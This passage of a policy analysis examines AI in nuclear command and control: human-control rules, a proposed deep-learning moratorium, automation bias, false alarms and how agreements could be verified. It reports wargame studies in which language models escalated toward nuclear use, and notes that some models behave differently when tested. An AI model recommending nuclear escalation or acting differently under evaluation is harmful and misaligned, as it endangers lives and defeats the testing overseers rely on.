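Extending the wide rule to everything that might inform a president would not solve the problem, because it could cover almost any intelligence tool. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the decision as the end of a process that involves many interdependent systems and may last minutes or weeks. Over several weeks, almost any of these tools could contribute to the decision. AI is also well established in related work. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of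 AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball quotes STRATCOM's commander as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission of interpreting large streams of data.

A more workable rule would apply when a report enters the nuclear chain, whatever system it came from. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* sets out minimum conditions that fit this approach: decision-makers must know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. STRATCOM could refuse any report of missile movements unless it came with a record of whether AI had made the identification and which analyst had looked at the original images. The conventional system could keep working as before.

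This would miss some cases. The note about AI can be lost as successive analysts rewrite a summary. A leader may also have formed an opinion from an ordinary intelligence briefing days before the nuclear staff were involved.

### Saltini's moratorium on deep learning

Alice Saltini has made the fullest proposal for an exclusion rule. In a European Leadership Network essay that looked ahead to the 2023 NPT preparatory session, Saltini called on all nine nuclear-armed states to adopt a moratorium on putting neural networks, the layered models used in deep learning, into their nuclear command systems. The five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states would start the talks. The moratorium would not cover the rule-based software already in service.

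The essay opens with an imagined war over Taiwan in 2029. An American deep-learning system that has never made a mistake in detecting test launches reports a salvo of missiles from Chinese submarines. An officer reviews the report but has no time for further checks, and the United States launches a counterattack. There were no missiles, and nobody can work out why the system reported them. Humans were in the loop throughout, so the narrow rule would not have prevented the counterattack.

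Saltini gives four reasons for a pause. An officer cannot follow how a neural network reached its conclusion. The network may confidently report something that is not there, for example by mistaking an atmospheric effect for a missile, or dismiss a real missile as a meteor. An adversary could tamper with its training data or craft signals that fool it. Finally, developers have so few real examples that they would have to train it largely on synthetic data. Su and colleagues report a similar concern about decision support, because there have been very few nuclear crises for a model to learn from.

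The essay cites the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests as a precedent. Weapons scientists turned to computer simulations and to experiments without a nuclear explosion, which made it easier for the United States to support the test-ban treaty. A pause on neural networks would similarly give governments time to study the technology and agree on standards.

The comparison with nuclear testing is weak because no government yet knows what it would give up by ruling out deep learning in missile warning. By 1992 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and had a good idea of what it would lose by stopping.

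A more common objection is that the tools are too useful to ban. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that it is "profoundly wrong" to say a US commission on AI recommended "no AI in NC3" in 2021. The commission wanted restrictions only on decisions to use nuclear weapons, and McGuire thinks AI has to be present throughout the rest of the system. Saltini's proposal is narrower than "no AI in NC3", but it would still stop many of the tools McGuire has in mind. Messmer (2025) takes a position between the two in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, arguing that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, but only if people understand its risks better.

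The moratorium also has no clear end. At one point the essay says it should last until the technology is "fully explainable", and at another until states have criteria for using neural networks or the models have become substantially more interpretable and reliable. The second condition could take a few years to meet and the first might never be met, so a government would want to know which one applied before signing.

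In the later policy brief, Saltini instead proposes risk thresholds, on the principle that an AI failure should never have catastrophic consequences. A vision model that nobody can check would be dangerous as the main source of missile warnings, but it might be beneficial as a backup to other systems if engineers had largely dealt with false outputs and hacking. Thresholds are a better rule than a complete ban, though they are harder to write down, and each state would probably judge its own systems leniently.

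The complete ban does have one important advantage, which is that it does not rely on an officer to notice the machine's mistakes.

### How far people defer to machines

Automation bias means trusting a machine too much, and algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice one should have accepted. If automation bias is strong among warning officers, the wide rule offers little protection, because officers will confirm whatever the screen shows.

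Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, and had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds the cadet then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which was the basis of *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

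In the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. These percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers estimate rates of about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and experience with AI.

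The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably exaggerates their distrust. The researchers counted people as following the advice only if they changed their answer. Judging by the number of trials, the figure includes people whose answer was already right.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible when identifying aircraft but riskier in missile warning, where a system can have a perfect record for 20 years without ever having had to detect an attack. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.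 The officer in Saltini's imagined war was also relying on a system that had always been highly accurate.

People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

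The 8% figure should not be applied directly to a warning centre. The cadets were students who faced no consequences for a wrong answer and did not have to stay alert through months of quiet shifts. The experiment also did not test whether people notice a problem when the machine gives no alert. Its results give some hope that training reduces automation bias, though the researchers could not prove that training explained the difference between the groups. Even the cadets sometimes accepted bad advice that they could have checked by looking at the picture, and an officer using a neural network may have nothing so easy to check.

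### Language models in simulated crises

Several research teams have asked language models what to do in a nuclear crisis. Their results are relevant to models that rank a president's options, but not to missile classifiers, which perform a different task.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known early studies, which date from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models play invented countries and found that most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues ran a US–China war game without nuclear options, in which the models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies.

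In February 2026, Payne published the results of a tournament of 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models, or two copies of one model, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose an action without seeing the other's choice, from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used them in every game with a deadline.

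The rules of the game explain much of this. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In some scenarios, a player was told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding.

Jensen and colleagues used a much larger and simpler test. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied some of the wording and the country the model was advising, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave every prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

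Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. On average, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. The researchers do not call this a bias, because countries' actual nuclear doctrines differ.

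*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests nine models in a game where launching always wins. Only the model's side has nuclear weapons, the enemy cannot retaliate, and Touchent tells the model in the prompt that the leadership expects to win. Several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when he presented the scenario as a board game. Five launched in most runs under every condition. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs.

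Models used nuclear weapons almost never in some tests and almost always in others. None of these rates predicts what a model would recommend to a real president. A military would give its model classified data and its own instructions, and the developers of all these models have since released newer ones. The two larger 2026 studies did not compare the models with human players or experts, and none of the three studies tested whether a leader would take a model's advice. The multiple-choice format also distorts the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, often to combine options or attach conditions.

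In the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. This inconsistency is harder to attribute to the rules of a game. An officer who asked such a model once might advise the president to make a nuclear threat when a second try would have produced a conventional one.

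A wide rule could require officers to run the model many times and show the president how much the answers varied. That would expose the inconsistency but not make the advice good. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often. Military staff can already prepare and compare options without a language model, and none of these studies shows that a model would do it better. The case for exclusion is therefore fairly strong for ranking a president's options, and stronger than for missile warning.

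### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

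Early on 3 June 1980, American warning displays showed two incoming missiles, then hundreds. The numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked the sensors, which showed no missiles. The same fault returned three days later, and engineers traced it to a failed computer chip worth less than a dollar.

On 26 September 1983, the Oko system falsely reported one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer who dismissed the alarm as a malfunction, had no second source to consult because ground radar could not yet have detected the missiles. He later said that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles and that he did not trust the new system.

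None of these alarms involved machine learning, so a ban on deep learning would not have prevented any of them. The narrow rule would not have helped either, since it would allow a system that sent alarms straight to a president. In each case, officers further down the chain of command recognised the error, and only the wide rule protects their role.

Supporters of an exclusion rule draw another lesson from Petrov. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US defence research body, argues that he could overrule his console because he understood how Oko worked and how it could fail. An official is much less able to overrule a deep-learning model that puts the probability of a launch at 94% when there is no way to reconstruct how it produced that figure.

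The three cases are also weak evidence that people can be relied on. If officers had believed one of these alarms, it might have led to nuclear war, so nearly all the alarms historians can study are ones that somebody recognized as false.

### How much an alarm should be believed

A simple calculation shows why even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a system examines 100,000 sensor events a year, such as flashes of heat and radar tracks, and wrongly reports an attack for one in a million. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, and that the system would detect 99% of attacks. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody knows the true ones.

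| | Original system | System with a tenth of the false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year | 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Real alarms a year | 0.0001 × 0.99 = 0.000099 | 0.000099 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 0.000099 ÷ 0.100099, or about 1 in 1,000 | 0.000099 ÷ 0.010099, or about 1 in 100 |

Attacks are so rare that most alarms are false, and a model's "94%" can mislead for the same reason. If developers trained the model on equal numbers of launches and harmless events, it may treat launches as common and assign 94% to an alarm that is almost certainly false.

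Supporters of AI in missile warning can argue that better software would reduce false alarms. If it cut them tenfold, officers would face one a century instead of one a decade, and each alarm would deserve ten times as much belief. Every false alarm carries some risk of war, so banning the software would mean accepting a higher risk.

Supporters of an exclusion rule can answer that 99 out of 100 alarms would still be false, while officers would be more inclined to believe them. Suppose the old system produces 0.1 false alarms a year and officers fail to recognise 1% of them. One then gets past the officers every 1,000 years on average. If the new system produces a tenth as many false alarms, but officers trust it more and fail to recognise 10% of them, one still gets past every 1,000 years. Nobody has measured these failure rates for warning officers, so either side could be right.

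The result also depends heavily on the chance of an attack, which in a grave crisis might be 1 in 100 for the year. An alarm would then be real about 9% of the time with the original system and about 50% of the time with the improved one. Better software would be most informative when leaders were most likely to act on it, which supports both arguments.

Fewer false alarms may also mean more missed attacks, because engineers can often reduce one only by accepting more of the other. The calculation leaves out this tradeoff because it holds the detection rate at 99%. Su and colleagues note that the fear of missing a stealthy strike can push states to automate faster.

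A second, independent sensor would help far more than the tenfold improvement. Suppose a radar confirms only one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms and 99% of their real ones. An alarm that both systems report would then be real about half the time, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the satellites alone.

This works only if the two sources do not share the same mistakes. If one neural network merges the satellite and radar data before anyone sees either, a single error can make both appear to confirm an attack. States could therefore adopt a narrower exclusion than Saltini's, allowing deep learning to analyse data from one sensor or offer an extra opinion, but not to merge the separate sources or replace an officer's view of the raw data. Officers would keep the kind of check that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. Militaries would resist even this limit, because merging data from many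 sensors into one picture is among the main things they want AI to do.

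## Whether compliance could be checked

Whatever limits governments agreed on, each would want to know whether the others were keeping to them. Past arms control agreements mostly limited large objects, which made checking feasible. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and an inspector can visit it and count the warheads.

Inspectors can tell similar weapons apart. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although their first stages were identical. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

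A warning centre looks the same from space whether its computers run rule-based programs or deep learning. Operators can also change software quickly, so a government could show inspectors an approved program and load a different one after they left. Inspectors would also need access to computers in the command posts, radar stations and communications networks that a rival would most like to understand before an attack.

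Even an honest government might struggle to prove that it was complying. If it gave inspectors a complete model, they still could not predict how the model would behave in a crisis, because researchers cannot yet read a neural network the way they read a written rule. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested. Help Net Security compares them to malware that stays inactive until it has left the test environment.

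Lin (2025) concludes that states are unlikely to agree on limits because verification would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. This is convincing for a treaty that depends on inspections, but less so for political declarations, since most nuclear-armed states have already promised human control without any means of checking each other.

### Enough monitoring, but not too much

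In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals spend heavily on weapons, even when both would be better off agreeing not to, because they refuse the inspections an agreement would need. A state could remove its rival's fear of cheating, the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, by letting the rival look wherever it wanted. But the rival would also learn other things, such as how best to attack the base it was inspecting.

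Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than is safe, the two states cannot make a deal.

Coe and Vaynman put this into a mathematical model. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, an agreement can deter cheating if, in each period:

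> chance of being found out × value of the agreement ≥ chance that cheating succeeds × gain from success − cost of trying

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state values the agreement at 20, would gain 100 from successful cheating, and would lose 1 by attempting it. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, its expected net gain is 9, so the chance of detection must be at least 45% to deter it. If the chance of success is 20%, the expected net gain is 19 and the chance of detection must be at least 95%. Software can be changed quickly, so a rule about it would need the more demanding kind of monitoring wherever cheating offered a real advantage.

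The argument has some historical support. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. They failed to limit aircraft, which civilian factories could produce. Inspectors would have had to visit those factories and military stores, and Britain did not want anyone to discover how low its stocks had fallen.

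In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The compromise was a later US proposal for access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would detect a banned missile leaving the gate without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the tradeoff is worst when the banned item is small, quick to deploy, similar to permitted items and close to other secrets. AI in a nuclear command system has all four traits. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect and report only whether a state was complying. The precedent is discouraging, because the United States reportedly used the UN inspection mission in Iraq to gather intelligence.

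New technology may not solve the problem either. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a later article by Vaynman, warns that tools which make an agreement easier to monitor can also make espionage more effective.

### What inspectors would need to see

To confirm that a state was following the narrow rule, inspectors would have to trace every route by which a launch order could reach a weapon, including the emergency routes for use after an attack on the leadership. No government would allow this, since a rival could use the same information to decide which links to cut. But the narrow rule can survive with very little monitoring because a state would gain so little by secretly breaking it. Coe and Vaynman set aside cases in which a state has no wish to arm, because nobody needs an agreement there. A promise could still help in such a case if a rival wrongly believed that a machine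 was in charge and planned accordingly.

To check compliance with the wide rule, inspectors would have to watch people at work. A demonstration could show that an officer can compare an alert with the raw sensor data, but not that officers do so on an ordinary night shift. Records of real alerts would be better evidence, but a rival could also use them to work out what the sensors miss.

Negotiators might copy the INF sensor and install a sealed device that reported only whether a person had confirmed each alert. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, wants future AI agreements to separate evidence of compliance from nearby secrets in this way. Daley is writing about the computing power used to train large models, which is much easier to observe than a command post, and still calls it conjecture that the separation would hold against a hostile state. A state could also cheat by routing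 alerts around the device, and a recorded confirmation would not prove that the officer had checked anything.

An exclusion rule is the hardest to check. Inspectors would have to examine all the software used in a given function to establish that it contained no neural network, and then make sure that nobody changed it. Watching large data centres would probably not help, because a model that classifies radar tracks can be far smaller than a chatbot. The temptation to cheat would also be greater than under the narrow rule. No workable way to monitor an exclusion rule exists at present, and only parts of one exist for the wide rule.

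Governments decide partly on political grounds how much doubt about compliance they will tolerate. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Governments could do something similar with AI by agreeing on who decides to launch and leaving missile warning for later, but this would postpone limits on the part of the system where the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 began.

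### The 1994 promise not to aim missiles

In the *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994), Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised to order the "detargeting" of their strategic missiles by 30 May 1994, but neither side could check whether the other had kept the promise. The two countries would then no longer operate nuclear forces, day to day, "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries".

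In *Nukes Without Targets*, published in The Moscow Times, Vladimir Kozin, an arms control official at the Russian foreign ministry, traced the idea of detargeting to a small office in the ministry soon after the failed coup of August 1991. Yeltsin told the UN in January 1992 that it was obsolete for Russia and the NATO nuclear states to aim their weapons at each other, and he discussed detargeting with Clinton the following year. The main purpose of detargeting was to bring military routine into line with a better political relationship.

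The change on the American side was real but small. According to FAS's *Mutual Detargeting*, three types of missile no longer held any target data. The computers of a fourth, the Minuteman III, needed a constant reference point, so crews set them to areas of open ocean. A Minuteman III launched by accident would then land in the sea. In 2011 a Pentagon official told Congress that the United States still followed the practice for this reason (Aftergood 2012, *DoD Responds to Questions on Nuclear Targeting*).

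It is unclear whether Russia's missiles became any safer. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) wrote in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* that a Russian missile launched without a programmed target would automatically switch back to its wartime one. The journalist Pavel Felgenhauer thought that Russian missiles apparently received their targets with the launch signal, in which case there was very little targeting data to remove (The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*). These accounts are hard to reconcile, and outside observers could not settle the matter because they could not inspect the missiles.

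Both sides could also reverse de-targeting almost at once. Blair and colleagues said commanders could reload the target coordinates within seconds. *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative* (Waller, 1997) reports that in 1995 the head of Russia's missile forces told American television he could retarget and launch most of his missiles "in a matter of minutes". Kozin thought each side could verify de-targeting by using satellites to read tamper-proof tags on the computer of each of the other's missiles, but admitted that this would hardly work for submerged submarines.

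The sharpest criticism was about how Clinton used the agreement. Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman, counted 130 times that Clinton had said Russian missiles no longer pointed at Americans. In the debate recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), Weldon complained that voters who believed this would see no need for defence spending. Weldon had an obvious political motive, but Ron Dellums, the Democrat who opposed Weldon's proposal on technical grounds, shared the concern that Clinton was presenting an unverified promise as a fact.

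The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) notes that supporters valued the agreement as a symbol of improved relations. Britain and Russia made the same promise to each other in February 1994, and China and Russia did so later that year. In their *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (2022), all five members reaffirmed that none of their nuclear weapons were aimed at each other or at any other state. When Russia raised the readiness of its nuclear forces a month later, other governments had no way under the statement to check where Russian missiles were aimed.

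An unverifiable promise about AI could do about as much good as a promise not to aim missiles at a rival, and perhaps slightly more, because it would take longer to reverse. Entering new coordinates takes seconds, whereas removing a human check from a warning centre would mean rewriting procedures and retraining crews. But the AI promise would do harm if a president told the public that humans controlled a rival's missiles when the only evidence was the rival's word.

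Blair and colleagues preferred physical changes that inspectors could see. Crews could pin open the switches that allow a missile's engines to ignite. Someone would then have to enter each silo and remove the pin before a launch. Inspectors could have checked this under the arms treaty then in force. The same measure would stop any software from launching those missiles by itself, so it would enforce part of a rule on AI without anyone examining a program. The drawback is that neither country could launch those missiles quickly on warning.

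### What governments could exchange instead

Governments can still give each other some information without inspections. The five kinds that come up most often differ in how much a cheating government could hide.

**Published doctrine.** According to War on the Rocks, the United States published a policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012, adopted ethical principles for military AI in 2020 and updated the weapons policy in 2023. A similar document on nuclear command would show which functions a government reserves for people and whether it accepts the wide rule. Outsiders still could not tell from it whether officers follow the policy, so a government that cheated could hide almost anything. A journalist or legislator might discover that American practice had departed from the published policy, but such a discovery is much less likely in China or North Korea. The five NPT nuclear-weapon states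 could publish their policies in their NPT reports, and India and Pakistan could make their statements in the First Committee.

Governments could describe the human steps in a launch order by stating how many people must act after the leader gives the order and which of them can stop it. They could leave out how long the steps take, since that information could help an attacker. An article in War on the Rocks puts the time that American crews need to arm, target and fire at two to seven minutes for land-based missiles and 15 to 20 minutes for submarines. The descriptions would tell other states where humans are supposed to be involved, but not whether a second, automatic route existed. The P5 process is the best place to share them because its members can compare descriptions in private. The descriptions should also cover the warning stage, where the human role is more in doubt than at launch.

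Two governments could compare their testing standards, including how often they retest a model after an update, what error rate they accept, and whether they test the officers together with the software. This would show how seriously each takes the problem. A government could cheat by following a weaker standard or waiving the tests in a crisis, and a rival might learn from a very detailed standard which conditions the system had never faced. But each side could adopt a good idea from the other without trusting the other to follow it.

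Technical work can start before a political agreement, as it did for the test-ban treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the treaty later used many of them. Daley argues that such work on AI would need much shorter cycles. The US–China dialogue on AI could host it, since Washington has said it expects to share testing methods there. A wider group could meet under Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an initiative whose working groups Su and colleagues recommend for exchanges on AI.

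Officials from two countries could hold a joint exercise on AI failure, acting out a crisis in which an invented warning system reports an attack that is not happening. Each side would learn whom the other would call, how long it would wait and what evidence would persuade it that an event was an accident. Nobody would have to discuss a real system, so the security risk is low. But participants could pretend to be more cautious than their governments are, and neither side would learn about the software the other has in service. The European Leadership Network has already simulated crises of this kind with experts from the P5 countries, so the P5 process could try one with officials. India and Pakistan would probably benefit more, but they have no regular forum for it.

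**Notification of AI incidents.** Governments would use these notices to tell a rival about a particular failure when the rival most needed to know. A government has a good reason to send one if the other side may have seen something alarming, such as bombers preparing to take off. If its officers dismissed a false alarm without any outward sign, it could easily hide the incident, and might want to because a notice would expose a weakness. A government could also falsely describe a deliberate cyberattack as a malfunction. Bilateral channels suit these notices best, and the Cold War agreements already provide one between Washington and Moscow.

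A notice also has to reach the right people. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was carrying an American probe to study the northern lights, but Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for emergency use for the first time. After about eight minutes, officers established that the rocket was heading out to sea. Norway had informed Russia weeks earlier, but Blair and colleagues write that the message never reached the officers who needed it. Any agreement on AI incidents should therefore name the warning centre that receives each notice and include regular test messages.

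Of the five, incident notices and joint exercises are the most useful, because they can help in a crisis even if neither side can verify anything. Published doctrine is easier to obtain but gives the least information about practice.

### Cheating and erosion

A government could cheat by secretly installing a banned system, but human control can also erode without anyone deciding to break a promise. A software update might start sorting alerts by importance, and officers might then stop looking at the ones near the bottom. A commander might cut the night shift because the system has been reliable. Su and colleagues point out that some contractors and subcontractors in the nuclear supply chain are likely to adopt AI, so a component could change without the people who wrote the national policy knowing.

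The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* says that having a human in the loop has meant in practice that people checked and analysed what the systems reported, dealt with technical faults and made the decision to launch. A state could remove people from most of the checking, analysis and fault handling, leave them the launch decision and still say that a human was in the loop. Saltini and Pan, writing in War on the Rocks, treat human-machine interaction as a problem that remains even if every nuclear-armed state declares its commitment to human control.

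A state can catch a rival cheating only with evidence that does not depend on the rival's honesty, such as intercepted messages or a defector's account. Such evidence may come by luck. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme from the United States for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Because detection is so uncertain, states can also try to reduce the gains from cheating. For example, a rival gains less by secretly using AI to plan a first strike if the other country's submarines would survive it.

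Erosion is easier to deal with in one respect, because the government concerned would want to find it. National fail-safe reviews are better suited to this than foreign inspectors. Reviewers could record how often officers overrule the software and how long they spend on each alert, and compare the figures from year to year. If officers overruled the software less often, it could mean that the software had improved or that they had stopped checking it. Reviewers could plant errors and see whether officers catch them, which would help to tell which.

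Governments could then exchange a few of these results, such as the share of planted errors that officers missed, without identifying the system or the site. A government could invent its figure, but one worried that its own officers were missing errors would need an accurate figure for its own use, and sharing it would show other governments what kind of evidence to collect.
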